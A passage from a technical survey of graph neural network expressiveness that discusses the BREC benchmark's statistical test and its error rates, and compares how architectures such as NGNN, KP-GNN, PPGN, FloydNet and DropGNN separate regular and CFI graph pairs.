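2. Compute the differences dᵢ = f(Gᵢ) − f(Hᵢ) for i = 1, …, 32.
3. Compute the mean d̄ of these vectors and their covariance matrix S, which records how much the 16 entries vary and how they vary together. Combine them into Hotelling's T-squared statistic, T² = 32 · d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄.
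4. As a control, repeat steps 1 to 3 with further copies of G in place of the copies of H.
5. Count the pair as separated if T² is above 72.34 for G and H and below 72.34 in the control.

T² measures the average difference relative to the fluctuations. Suppose the outputs were single numbers and the 32 differences had a standard deviation of 4 × 10⁻⁷. A mean difference of 10⁻⁷ would give T² = 32 × 0.25² = 2, which is unremarkable, while a mean difference of 0.01 would give about 20 billion. Multiplying the outputs and their fluctuations by a thousand would not change T², so the same threshold can be used for models with outputs of very different sizes.

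The value 72.34 comes from a theorem about normally distributed noise. If the q differences are independent draws from a d-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero, then T² is distributed as (q − 1)d/(q − d) times a variable from the F-distribution with d and q − d degrees of freedom. For q = 32 and d = 16, the factor is 31. A variable from the F-distribution with 16 and 16 degrees of freedom exceeds about 2.33 in 5% of cases, and 31 times the unrounded value is 72.34. So under these assumptions, a pair that the model cannot separate passes step 3 with probability 5%.

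Wang and Zhang repeat the whole procedure with ten random seeds. They accept a model's results only if no control exceeds the threshold under any seed. They then report the best of the ten scores, because they want to know how much the model can achieve.

Testing a single configuration on all 400 pairs with ten seeds means training 4,000 networks. Because this takes so much computation, Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026), in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts*, ran only the first 260 pairs, which leave out the CFI, 4-vertex and distance-regular pairs. 3-WL separates 210 of these 260 pairs (81%) but 67.5% of the full set, so percentages on the two sets are not comparable.

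*Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It counts two graphs as separated if their descriptions differ by more than 10⁻⁶ in at least one entry. It computes the descriptions in double precision, with random parameters and no training, and also checks each graph under three random renumberings. Rounding errors in double precision are usually far below 10⁻⁶, so the rule is more likely to miss a real difference than to accept a false one, and its threshold is safer than 0.0001 in single precision.

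### What the test assumes

The 5% rate depends on the assumption that renumbering adds normally distributed noise to the output. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found no evidence in the literature for this common assumption, so they tested it by repeatedly summing arrays of a million numbers on graphics processors. The errors approached a normal distribution with one method of parallel summation but not with another.

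BREC's controls also suggest that the assumption is wrong. At a rate of 5%, about 20 of the 400 controls should exceed the threshold under each seed, or about 200 times in total over ten seeds, so almost no model would pass them all. Yet Wang and Zhang accept only models that do. The noise must therefore produce large values of T² much less often than the theorem predicts.

Results on pairs that a model provably cannot separate support the same conclusion. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) prove in *FloydNet* that FloydNet, a network that updates a vector for every ordered pair of nodes, cannot separate any pair of graphs that 3-WL cannot. If the test wrongly passed 5% of such pairs, FloydNet should have passed six or seven of the 130 BREC pairs that 3-WL cannot separate, and more in the best of several runs, but it passed none.

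The control still has a weakness because it compares copies of a single graph. Even if G and H have the same output in exact arithmetic, the network performs different additions on them, and the average rounding errors may differ. The mean difference would then be tiny but not zero, and with enough copies T² would exceed any threshold. The control could not reveal this, because the average error is the same for all random renumberings of G. FloydNet's results suggest that the effect is rare on BREC, at least in the double precision that FloydNet uses.

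### The adaptive variant's error rate

Wang and Zhang also describe a variant of the test that replaces 72.34 with a threshold measured separately for each pair. The variant computes p control statistics from copies of G and p from copies of H, and uses the largest of these 2p values as the threshold. They argue that the test statistic exceeds any given control with probability 1/2, so a pair the model cannot separate passes with probability 1/2^(2p).

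The proof multiplies the probabilities as if the 2p comparisons were independent, but they all involve the same test statistic. If it exceeds one control, it is probably large, so it is more likely to exceed the others too. For a model that cannot separate the graphs, the proof assumes that the test statistic and the controls are independent and have the same distribution. All 2p + 1 values are then equally likely to be the largest (ignoring ties), so the correct probability that the test statistic exceeds every control is 1/(2p + 1).

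| p | Controls | Stated rate, 1/2^(2p) | Correct rate, 1/(2p + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 21 |

The variant also requires one more control to stay below the threshold, but for p = 10 this only lowers the error rate from 1 in 21 to about 1 in 23. Reaching 1% would take roughly a hundred controls per pair. This does not affect the published BREC scores, because they come from the version with the fixed threshold of 72.34.

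### Trained and random weights

Wang and Zhang use the term "realised expressiveness" for what a practical, trained network achieves, as opposed to the expressive power of its architecture. They also tested networks with random weights to measure the effect of training. To find the best each architecture could achieve, they tested the same pairs of graphs with either a version that had exact hash functions in place of its layers or a colouring test of equal power.

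| Model | Random weights | Trained | Theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSN | 254 | 254 | 254 |
| NGNN | 166 | 166 | 167 |
| KP-GNN | 253 | 275 | 291 |
| I²-GNN | 267 | 281 | 301 |
| PPGN | 212 | 233 | 270 |
| DS-GNN | 80 | 222 | 243 |
| δ-k-LGNN | 58 | 216 | 267 |
| DropGNN | 8 | 177 | 251 |
| OSAN | 124 | 148 | 400 |

Training matters very little for some models, such as GSN, which receives counts of small patterns as input features, so most of the information that separates two graphs is computed before the network runs. It matters much more for DS-GNN, which runs message passing on many subgraphs and separates 80 pairs with random weights and 222 after training.

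In theory, random weights should often be enough. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) proves that a message-passing network with random weights and an analytic, non-polynomial activation function almost surely separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates, even with only one number per node. Tanh and sigmoid qualify, but ReLU does not. On 600 graphs from standard datasets, networks with each of three qualifying activation functions always matched 1-WL. ReLU networks failed on 17 graphs when they used one number per node, on 5 with 50 numbers, and on none with 100.

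The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and Amir and colleagues give no bound on the number of digits required. They also prove that outputs can be much closer together than inputs. Suppose one neighbourhood has the values a − ε and a + ε, and another has the value a twice. If the network applies a smooth function g before summing, the two sums differ by about g″(a)ε². An input difference of 0.001 can shrink to about 10⁻⁶ after one layer and 10⁻¹² after two. The network still separates the graphs in exact arithmetic, but the second difference is far too small for single precision when the values are around 1. Training can help by finding weights that enlarge such differences, which is one reason Wang and Zhang give for training.

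The number of samples limits the scores of networks that make random changes to the graph. DropGNN, which runs on versions of the graph with random nodes deleted, passed 177 pairs with 100 samples, 242 with 400 and 260 with 1,200, and ran out of memory with 1,600. With 800 and 1,200 samples, it passed more than the 251 pairs in the theoretical column. That figure is probably not a true upper limit, because it comes from marking one node at a time and DropGNN can delete several at once, though some of the additional passes could be false. OSAN's theoretical score of 400 assumes unlimited random edge deletions, while the tested version used 20 samples.

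### Where PPGN loses 37 pairs

In theory, PPGN separates the same graphs as 3-WL. Its scores by category show where the trained network falls short.

| | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| FloydNet | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |

PPGN separates 50 of the 140 pairs of regular graphs, the same number as 3-WL, so the limit there is in the architecture. The 37 pairs that 3-WL separates but PPGN misses are all CFI graphs, where the limit is in the trained network. A score on regular graphs alone would not have shown this gap between theory and practice.

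Wang and Zhang attribute the losses to the large radius of the CFI graphs. Even a method that uses the exact structure of everything within three steps of each node separates none of the CFI pairs, though it separates all 300 other pairs. 3-WL also needs several rounds to detect the differences. It separates 193 BREC pairs after one round, 217 after three, 264 after four and its maximum of 270 after five. The 53 pairs that take four or five rounds are probably mostly CFI pairs, since the other graphs in BREC are small.

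However, a lack of layers does not explain PPGN's result. The tested network had five layers, one for each round that 3-WL needs, and Wang and Zhang chose this number by adding layers until the score was best. PPGN also passed 233 pairs, at least 16 more than 3-WL separates in three rounds, so it detects some differences that 3-WL finds only after the third round. More likely, small differences get lost over several layers of limited width and precision. Wang and Zhang also mention over-smoothing, in which node vectors become more alike as networks get deeper.

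FloydNet shows that a trained network can separate the missing pairs. It separates exactly the pairs that 3-WL separates, even though its attention computes weighted averages, which Yu and colleagues note can lose information about how often a value occurs. For BREC they used 32 layers, only two numbers per pair of nodes, and double precision. Since the architecture, depth and precision all differ from PPGN's, the comparison does not show which of them made the difference.

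A larger radius has a similar drawback for models that look at subgraphs around each node. The subgraph contains more information, but the network may use it less well. NGNN scored best with a radius of 1, several others with 6, and models that also record distances, such as I²-GNN, with 8.

### The cost of imitating one round of 1-WL

On a regular graph without labels, 1-WL gives every node the same colour, so a network can imitate it trivially. But many stronger models run message passing on marked or altered copies of the graph, where 1-WL can produce many colours. These models can reach their theoretical power only if their layers keep those colours distinct.

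The classic constructions need large networks to simulate the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares them for graphs with n nodes. In both Xu and colleagues' and Morris and colleagues' constructions, message length grows in proportion to n. Xu and colleagues' network may need exponentially many parameters. Morris and colleagues' network needs only polynomially many, but its weights depend on the graph.

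Aamand and colleagues reduce the messages to a number of bits proportional to log n, and the number of parameters to a power of log n. They also prove that the messages cannot be substantially shorter. Their method gives each colour a random bit, and every node adds up its neighbours' bits. If two nodes have different multisets of neighbouring colours, their sums differ with a probability of at least one half. With 20 independent assignments of bits, the probability that the two nodes' sums agree every time is at most about one in a million. A small circuit generates bits that are random enough, so the network doesn't have to store one for every colour.

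These networks make occasional errors. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, ask what it costs to avoid errors entirely with one fixed set of weights for all graphs. For some families of graphs with m edges and diameter D, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to

D + m/(wp)

where each message consists of w numbers with p bits each. This may seem surprising, because a round of 1-WL only uses information from neighbours. But the network must also name the new colours. Nodes at opposite ends of the graph must get the same name if their old colours and neighbourhoods match and different names otherwise, and the supply of names is limited. Ensuring this can require communication across the whole graph.

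The network needs far less communication if it may fail occasionally and has many names available. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and a failure probability of 1%, one layer with random weights is enough if there are at least 150 million names, which takes 28 bits per message. If the weights may depend on the graph, one layer and 10 bits per message are enough, and the network never fails. In both cases, Cui and colleagues assume that each node can perform arbitrarily complex computations on the messages it receives.

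BREC trains a new network for every pair of graphs, so its procedure resembles the case in which the weights may depend on the graph. Handling many graphs with the same weights is harder. Even when suitable weights exist, they may be hard to find. Cui and colleagues prove that finding them can require a lot of communication when the nodes coordinate only along the graph's edges, but this result does not apply to ordinary training, where one computer has access to the whole graph.

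### Training on the pair that is tested

BREC trains each network on the same two graphs it is then tested on, so a pass only shows that training can find parameters that separate that pair. Those parameters might not separate any other pair. A model's total score combines results from up to 400 different networks, and any single network may not achieve it. Wang and Zhang also chose settings such as the subgraph radius and the number of layers based on BREC results, so the scores show how well a model can do after tuning on these graphs.

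KP-GNN separates 253 pairs with random, untrained weights, so its success on these pairs does not depend on weights fitted to the two graphs.

A model's failure to separate two graphs in a test does not show that its architecture cannot separate them, which requires a proof. For example, PPGN misses 37 CFI pairs that its architecture is able to separate. Its score on EXP is likewise inconclusive.

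Networks that are powerful in theory can also perform poorly on graphs they weren't trained on. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested how well networks provably more powerful than 1-WL count small patterns in graphs. Their counts became unreliable when the graphs were changed slightly or came from a different distribution than the training data. Even FloydNet, which distinguishes exactly the same BREC pairs as 3-WL, overfit at first when Yu and colleagues trained it to count patterns in whole graphs. Its error on new graphs fell from between 0.005 and 0.01 to almost zero only after they generated a larger training set of 50,000 random graphs.

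## What must be added to separate regular graphs

A message-passing network fails on regular graphs because every node receives identical messages, and neither more layers nor more training can change that. The designer has to add something, such as marks on nodes, counts of patterns, vectors for pairs of nodes, distances or random numbers. Nearly all of these additions separate the 6-cycle from the two triangles, but several cannot separate the 4×4 rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph.

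| Addition | Example | 6-cycle and two triangles | Rook's and Shrikhande graphs | BREC's regular pairs (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph around each node | NGNN | separates | fails | 48 |
| Marks on a node and one neighbour | I²-GNN | separates | separates | 100 |
| Description of the nodes at each distance | KP-GNN | separates | separates | 106 |
| Counts of patterns with up to four nodes | GSN | separates | separates | 99 |
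| Vectors for pairs of nodes | PPGN | separates | fails | 50 |
| Shortest-path distances | Graphormer | separates | fails | 12 |
| Random deletion of nodes | DropGNN | separates | separates | 41 |
| *For comparison:* 3-WL | – | separates | fails | 50 |
| *For comparison:* exact 2-hop neighbourhoods | – | separates | separates | 138 |

The two middle columns show what each architecture can do with suitable parameters. The last column gives the scores that Wang and Zhang published in 2024. Two of their percentages do not match their counts. They report 99 of 140 as 85%, but it is 70.7%, and 14 of 140 as 11.7%, but it is 10%.

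### Cutting out each node's surroundings

Zhang and Li (2021), in *Nested Graph Neural Networks*, run message passing on small pieces of the graph. Their network, NGNN, has four steps:

1. For every node v, copy the subgraph that contains all nodes within h steps of v and all edges among them.
2. Run the same message-passing network on each copy.
3. Combine the vectors in each copy into one vector, which becomes the vector of v.
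4. Combine the vectors of all nodes into one vector for the graph.

With h = 1, the copy around a node of the two triangles is a triangle, while the copy around a node of the 6-cycle is a path of three nodes. If every node starts with 1 and one layer adds the neighbours' numbers to its own, the triangle's nodes get 3, 3 and 3, which sum to 9, and the path's nodes get 2, 3 and 2, which sum to 7. Over all six copies, the totals are 54 and 42. Step 3 is essential because the central node has the value 3 in both. The difference comes from the two ends of the path, which each lost a neighbour when the subgraph was cut out.

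The same method fails on the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. With h = 1, each copy consists of a node and its six neighbours. The neighbours form two triangles in the rook's graph and a 6-cycle in the Shrikhande graph, but in both cases each neighbour is adjacent to the central node and two other neighbours, so message passing gives equal results. With h = 2, each copy is the whole graph, and message passing cannot distinguish the two whole graphs either. The same argument applies to any two connected strongly regular graphs with equal parameters.

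Zhang and Li prove that NGNN nevertheless separates almost all pairs of regular graphs with the same size n and degree r, meaning a share that approaches 1 as n grows. The theorem requires

3 ≤ r < √(2 log n)

and a subgraph height of about ½ · log n / log(r − 1). One layer of message passing can be enough. For n = 1,000 and r = 3, the height is 5. At lower heights, the subgraph around a typical node contains no cycles, so it is the same tree everywhere. At about this height it contains on the order of √n nodes, and some of its branches begin to meet.

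The degree condition is equivalent to n > e^(r²/2), which requires at least 91 nodes for degree 3, 2,981 for degree 4 and about 66 million for degree 6. A connected strongly regular graph of degree r has at most r² + 1 nodes, so it never satisfies the condition. The theorem therefore does not conflict with NGNN's failure on these graphs. BREC's simple regular pairs have at most ten nodes, so the theorem does not cover them either.

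NGNN scored 48 on BREC with h = 1. At this height it also fails on distance-regular graphs with equal parameters, because each node's neighbours form a regular graph of fixed size and degree. All 48 successes must therefore come from the 50 simple regular pairs. Height 1 also fails on graphs without triangles, such as the cube and the 8-cycle with opposite nodes joined, where every copy is a node with three leaves. Height 2 separates these two graphs, because each copy then contains seven nodes in the cube and all eight in the other graph.

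If a subgraph has at most c nodes, NGNN needs up to c times as many operations as plain message passing. In the example with 1,000 nodes of degree 3, c is at most 94. Zhang and Li measured a smaller slowdown on two datasets of small molecules. One pass through the training data took 183 seconds instead of 54 on one dataset, and 20 minutes instead of 10 on the other. Memory is a bigger problem. Their implementation holds a copy of the subgraph for every node, so it does not scale to datasets whose graphs have many nodes or high degrees.

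The subgraphs contain much more information than NGNN extracts from them. Wang and Zhang also used isomorphism-testing software to label each node with the exact structure of its surroundings. The labels separated 99 of the 140 regular pairs when they covered everything within one step of the node, 138 when they covered two steps, and all 140 when they covered three. These scores are not a realistic target for a network, because the whole of a connected strongly regular graph lies within two steps of any node, so computing the label means solving the isomorphism problem.

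### Marking one node or two

Giving one node a unique label before message passing also breaks the symmetry. If we mark node 1 of the 6-cycle, colour refinement groups the nodes by their distance from the mark, into classes of 1, 2, 2 and 1 nodes. In the two triangles, the classes have 1, 2 and 3 nodes, because no information about the mark reaches the other triangle. The network marks each node in a separate copy of the graph and combines the results as a multiset, so that the output doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered.

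Marking one node in each copy of a graph cannot separate more graphs than 3-WL, which separates 50 of the regular pairs. Colour refinement with one marked node also separates 50. So do several networks that run message passing on one subgraph per node, including a version of NGNN that labels each node with its distance from the centre. These labels mark the centre, since only the centre has distance 0. DS-GNN, which processes the subgraphs separately and then pools the results, separates 48.

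Marking two adjacent nodes is enough to separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. In both graphs, exactly two other nodes are adjacent to both marked nodes, and after one layer their vectors can differ from those of all other nodes. These two nodes are adjacent to each other in the rook's graph, because all four nodes lie in the same row or column, but they are not adjacent in the Shrikhande graph. The second layer can therefore separate the graphs.

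I²-GNN uses this idea by marking a node and one of its neighbours together. It needs a copy of the graph for each choice of node and neighbour, so a 16-node graph of degree 6 needs 96 copies, compared with 16 for a single mark. I²-GNN distinguished 100 of the 120 regular pairs it was tested on. To save time or memory, Wang and Zhang left out the 20 pairs that satisfy the 4-vertex condition. Even without these pairs and the 40 hardest CFI pairs, the evaluation took almost five hours, compared with 15 minutes for NGNN on the full set.

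Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, allow any number of marks. At depth 0, their network is an ordinary message-passing network. At depth d, it marks each node v in turn, runs a network of depth d − 1 on the marked graph, and gives v the resulting vector as a new feature. A final message-passing network then processes these features. They prove that a network of depth d cannot distinguish any graphs that (d + 2)-WL cannot, using the usual graph-learning name for the test, and that depth n is enough to separate all graphs with n nodes.

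They tested this on four collections of ten strongly regular graphs, with the same parameters within each collection and 30 renumbered copies of each graph. Networks of depth 1 performed no better than guessing. Networks of depth 2 recognised the graphs, including copies with numberings absent from training, even when each marked copy was restricted to the nodes within one step of the mark. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph show why one step can be enough. If we keep only x and its neighbours, mark a neighbour y, and then keep only y and its neighbours within that subgraph, four nodes remain. They form a 4-clique in the rook's graph and a 4-clique with one edge missing in the Shrikhande graph.

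With l layers at each depth, the network sends on the order of l · n^(d+2) messages, so each further mark multiplies the number of messages by about n. The network can process the marked copies one after another, so it needs to store only (d + 1) · n vectors. For a graph with 25 nodes and depth 2, that is 75 vectors, while a network with a vector for every ordered triple of nodes stores 15,625.

### Describing the nodes at each distance

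KP-GNN groups the other nodes by their distance from a given node and adds a description of the subgraph that each group forms. The two nodes at distance 1 are adjacent in a pair of separate triangles but not in a 6-cycle, so counting the edges in the subgraph distinguishes these graphs. Edge counts are not enough for the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. A node's neighbors form two triangles in the rook's graph and a 6-cycle in the Shrikhande graph, and both subgraphs have six edges. A description that includes distances within the subgraph tells them apart.

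KP-GNN separated 106 of the regular pairs, the most of any tested network. Wang and Zhang report that these include many of the strongly regular pairs and some that satisfy the 4-vertex condition. Preparing the 400 pairs before the networks ran took about 20 hours, while training and testing took less than 15 minutes. On the large CFI graphs, where the differences lie further away, KP-GNN separated only 11 of 100 pairs.

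### Counting small patterns

Another approach is to count small patterns in advance and give the counts to the network as features. GSN does this for all connected patterns with up to a chosen number of nodes. Triangle counts separate the 6-cycle from the two triangles, because the count is zero for every node in the 6-cycle and one for every node in the two triangles.

Triangle counts don't separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, because every node in either graph lies in six triangles. The four parameters of a strongly regular graph determine the counts of all three-node patterns. Counts of 4-cliques do separate the two graphs, because only the rook's graph has any.

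On BREC, Wang and Zhang's version of GSN with patterns of up to three nodes separated 48 regular pairs, and the version with up to four nodes separated 99. Attaching the three-node counts to edges instead of nodes raised the total number of separated pairs from 105 to 159 out of 400, but the number of regular pairs stayed at 48. Four-node counts cannot separate two graphs that satisfy the 4-vertex condition with equal parameters, so separating them would require patterns with five or more nodes.

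The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the patterns. A graph with 35 nodes has 52,360 sets of four nodes, and one with 198 nodes, the largest size in BREC, has about 62 million. But the program has to count the patterns only once per graph, and an ordinary message-passing network can use the counts.

The kind of count matters too. Soeteman and ten Cate gave a network counts of cycles of length 3 to 10, and it did no better than guessing on their strongly regular graphs. They counted homomorphisms, which let a cycle repeat nodes, so their counts equal the numbers of closed walks. The four parameters of a strongly regular graph determine these numbers for every length. Degrees are even less informative, because every node in a regular graph has the same degree. *Message-passing graph persistence* reports that adding nodes in order of degree and recording how the graph's pieces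 change distinguishes almost none of BREC's pairs.

### Vectors for pairs and triples of nodes

PPGN stores a vector for every ordered pair of nodes and so imitates 3-WL. It arranges the vectors in matrices with one row and one column per node. Each layer applies a small neural network to every entry and then multiplies two of the resulting matrices. The product's entry for the pair (x, y) is the sum, over all nodes w, of the first matrix's entry for (x, w) times the second's entry for (w, y), so the layer takes account of common neighbours.

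Multiplying the adjacency matrix A by itself is enough to separate the 6-cycle from the two triangles. The entry of A² for a pair of adjacent nodes is 1 in the two triangles and 0 in the 6-cycle.

PPGN fails to distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph for the same reason as 3-WL. Every matrix it computes has one value on the diagonal, one for adjacent pairs and one for non-adjacent pairs, and these values are the same for both graphs. For example, A² has 6 on the diagonal and 2 everywhere else. PPGN distinguished all 50 simple regular pairs and none of the other 90.

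Multiplying two matrices takes on the order of n³ steps, so it is slow for large graphs but fast for small ones on a graphics processor. PPGN's evaluation took 156 seconds, the shortest time of any network that Wang and Zhang ran on all 400 pairs.

A network that stores a vector for each triple of nodes can detect 4-cliques directly. Three mutually adjacent nodes always have exactly one common neighbour in the rook's graph, the fourth square in their row or column, but none in the Shrikhande graph. Yu and colleagues extended FloydNet, which works on pairs of nodes, to triples and quadruples. The version for triples distinguished all 140 pairs of regular graphs. A layer that works on tuples of k nodes takes on the order of n^(k+1) steps, so for a graph with 198 nodes, n^(k+1) rises from 7.8 million for pairs to 1.5 billion for triples.

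### Pairs of edges

Yang applies the same pair test to the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph. Two nodes in the line graph are adjacent if their edges share an endpoint. A pair of these nodes can represent up to four nodes of the original graph, because each edge has two endpoints.

The line graph of a cycle is a cycle of the same length, so taking line graphs leaves the 6-cycle and the two triangles unchanged. Colour refinement still fails to separate them, and the pair test still succeeds. In the line graph of the rook's graph or the Shrikhande graph, the common neighbours of two edges ab and cd with no shared endpoint are the edges that join a or b to c or d. There are four such edges exactly when a, b, c and d form a 4-clique. Each 4-clique splits into two disjoint edges in three ways, which gives six ordered pairs of edges. The rook's graph has eight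 4-cliques and therefore 48 such pairs, while the Shrikhande graph has none, so one round of the pair test separates their line graphs.

Yang proves that 3-WL on line graphs separates every pair of graphs that 3-WL separates on the originals, provided that every connected component has at least one edge and is neither a triangle nor a node with three leaves. Those two graphs have the same line graph. The proof is also available in the proof-checking language Lean. Colour refinement, by contrast, separates fewer graphs after the transformation than before.

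On BREC, the test separated 359 pairs in total, including 139 of the 140 regular pairs. It missed one distance-regular pair and 40 CFI pairs. A network built on the same idea separated exactly the same pairs without any training, so the network's success comes from working on pairs of edges and not from learned weights.

For a graph with m edges, the line-graph test needs m² pair vectors and on the order of m³ steps per layer. The rook's graph has 48 edges, so each layer takes 110,592 steps, compared with 65,536 for triples of its nodes. The line graph takes fewer steps than triples when the number of nodes exceeds d³/8, where d is the degree. This holds for any degree-3 graph but not for the dense graphs in SR25, where Yang found 4-WL to be faster. Each test also separates some graphs that the other misses. The line-graph test separates a CFI-like pair, and 4-WL separates certain graphs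 built from systems of triples on 13 points.

### Distances, walks and eigenvalues

In a graph transformer, every node exchanges information with every other node, so the architecture does not depend on the edges. The graph's structure has to enter through positional encodings, which are numbers attached to nodes or pairs of nodes. Graphormer uses the length of the shortest path between two nodes.

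Shortest paths separate the 6-cycle from the two triangles, because only the second graph has infinite distances.

Distances between nodes cannot separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. Both have diameter 2, so any two distinct nodes are at distance 1 if they are adjacent and distance 2 if they are not. Every node in either graph therefore has six others at distance 1 and nine at distance 2. Distances also fail to separate any other two regular graphs of diameter 2 with equal size and degree. These include all connected strongly regular graphs with equal parameters, but also K3,3 and the triangular prism, which many weaker methods separate. Small regular graphs often have diameter 2, which probably explains why an exact test based on distances separated only 14 of the 140 regular pairs and Graphormer separated 12.

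Eigenvalues and eigenvectors contain more information than distances, but they also fail on strongly regular graphs. The 6-cycle has the eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2, and the two triangles have 2 twice and −1 four times, so eigenvalues separate them. But the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph have the same eigenvalues. Eigenvectors are not unique, so modern encodings use the projection onto each eigenspace, the space of all eigenvectors for one eigenvalue. The projection is a matrix with one entry for each pair of nodes. For both 16-node graphs, the entries are as follows.

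| Eigenvalue of A | Diagonal | Adjacent nodes | Non-adjacent nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 2/16 | −2/16 |
| −2 | 9/16 | −3/16 | 1/16 |

The entries depend only on whether two nodes are equal, adjacent or non-adjacent. This is because the projections are combinations of powers of A, and every power of A is a combination of I, A and J, where I is the identity matrix and J the matrix of ones. The second fact follows from the equation A² = 4I + 2J in the discussion of strongly regular graphs. Walk counts, random-walk probabilities and effective resistance also depend only on whether the nodes are equal, adjacent or non-adjacent. Effective resistance is the electrical resistance between two nodes if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. In both graphs, it is 5/16 between adjacent nodes and 3/8 between non-adjacent ones.

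Flora, Black and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* that complete spectral encodings and complete walk encodings have the same power, which lies between 1-WL and 3-WL, so neither can separate more than 50 of BREC's regular pairs. Computing the complete encodings takes on the order of n³ steps, so practitioners often keep only the first few eigenspaces or the first few powers of A. Flora and colleagues prove that these truncated versions are not equivalent.

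A truncated spectral encoding can even fail to separate pairs that 1-WL separates. For example, one graph consists of four copies of the complete graph K10 in a row, with edges joining corresponding nodes of consecutive copies. The other is built the same way from K5,5, which has two groups of five nodes and all edges between the groups. The two graphs have different degrees, so 1-WL separates them in one round. Spectral encodings usually come from the Laplacian, the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal minus the adjacency matrix. Its four smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41 in both graphs, and their eigenvectors are also the same because they are constant within each copy. The differences between K10 and K5,5 affect only eigenvalues of 5 and above.

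Truncated walk encodings have a different weakness, which is that their walks can be too short to go around a cycle. For example, walks of up to 24 steps give the same numbers to every node in a 100-cycle and in two separate 50-cycles. The eigenspace for the eigenvalue 0 is enough to separate these graphs. Its projection has the entry 1/100 for every pair of nodes in the 100-cycle, while in the two 50-cycles the entry is 1/50 for nodes in the same cycle and 0 for nodes in different cycles. Flora and colleagues recommend combining encodings of different types when only truncated ones are practical to compute.

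### Identifiers and random changes

If every node has a unique identifier, a message-passing network can detect cycles. In the two triangles, a node's own identifier can return to it after three steps, but in the 6-cycle only after an even number. With enough layers, a node can also collect the list of edges among its neighbours, which separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. In principle, identifiers separate any two non-isomorphic graphs.

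Identifiers make the output depend on an arbitrary choice of which node gets which number. Six nodes numbered 1 to 6 can form two triangles in 10 ways and a 6-cycle in 60. A network has to learn that the 10 versions are all one graph and the 60 versions are all another. The rook's graph has about 18 billion numbered versions, and the Shrikhande graph has about 109 billion. Training can cover only a tiny share of them, and nothing guarantees that the network treats the rest correctly.

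On their strongly regular graphs, Soeteman and ten Cate tested a network that gave every node its own label using a Tinhofer ordering, a procedure that chooses arbitrarily between nodes that colour refinement cannot distinguish. The network did not generalise to renumbered copies that it had not seen in training. Their depth-2 network did, because it marks every node in turn and so makes no arbitrary choices.

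Averaging the output over all numberings would restore invariance, but a 16-node graph has about 21 trillion of them. Random features are a compromise in which the network draws new random numbers each time it runs. Two isomorphic graphs then have the same distribution of outputs, although individual outputs differ, and the average over many runs approaches a value that does not depend on the numbering. Zhang and Li point out that this slows training.

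DropGNN uses random node deletions instead of random features. It runs message passing on many copies of the graph, each with random nodes deleted, and combines the results. Deleting one node turns the 6-cycle into a path of five nodes and the two triangles into a triangle and a separate edge. Colour refinement separates the resulting graphs in two rounds, because the ends of the path have neighbours of degree 2 while the ends of the separate edge have neighbours of degree 1.

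Deleting one node does not help separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, because it has the same effect as marking the node. Deleting two adjacent nodes helps because their two common neighbours are then the only nodes of degree 4, and these are adjacent in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph. The network has to detect this difference in an average over many copies with different deletions.

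DropGNN's random noise is much larger than rounding errors. When Wang and Zhang counted two graphs as different if their outputs differed by more than 0.1, DropGNN appeared to separate all 400 BREC pairs, but also all 400 pairs of identical graphs. BREC's statistical test avoids this mistake, but it can detect a real difference only if that difference stands out from the noise.

| Copies per graph | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
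|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed (of 400) | 177 | 222 | 242 | 253 | 260 |

The scores rise with the number of copies because averaging reduces the noise. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of copies, so it is about a twelfth as large with 1,200 copies as with 100. The test statistic T² divides the squared difference by this variance, so a real difference of the same size contributes about twelve times as much. More pairs therefore exceed the threshold, although each doubling adds fewer than the one before. The score of 41 regular pairs in the first table comes from 100 copies, so it partly reflects the small sample. OSAN passed 8 with only 20 samples.

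### The best results in 2025 and 2026

Wang and Zhang wrote in 2024 that BREC was far from saturated, since the best network, I²-GNN, distinguished 281 of its 400 pairs. Later networks have distinguished almost all of them. The table combines results from Yang, Yu and colleagues, and *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (Ma, Pal and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Regular pairs (of 140) | All pairs (of 400) | Why it passes more than 50 regular pairs |
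|---|---|---|---|
| PPGT | 50 | 234 | it does not |
| PPGT with I²-GNN's encodings | 120 | 304 | features from another network |
| FloydNet, pairs | 50 | 270 | it does not |
| FloydNet with KP-GNN's features | 106 | 326 | precomputed features |
| Line-graph network | 139 | 359 | pairs of edges |
| FloydNet, triples | 140 | 380 | triples of nodes |
| FloydNet, quadruples | 140 | 399 | quadruples of nodes |

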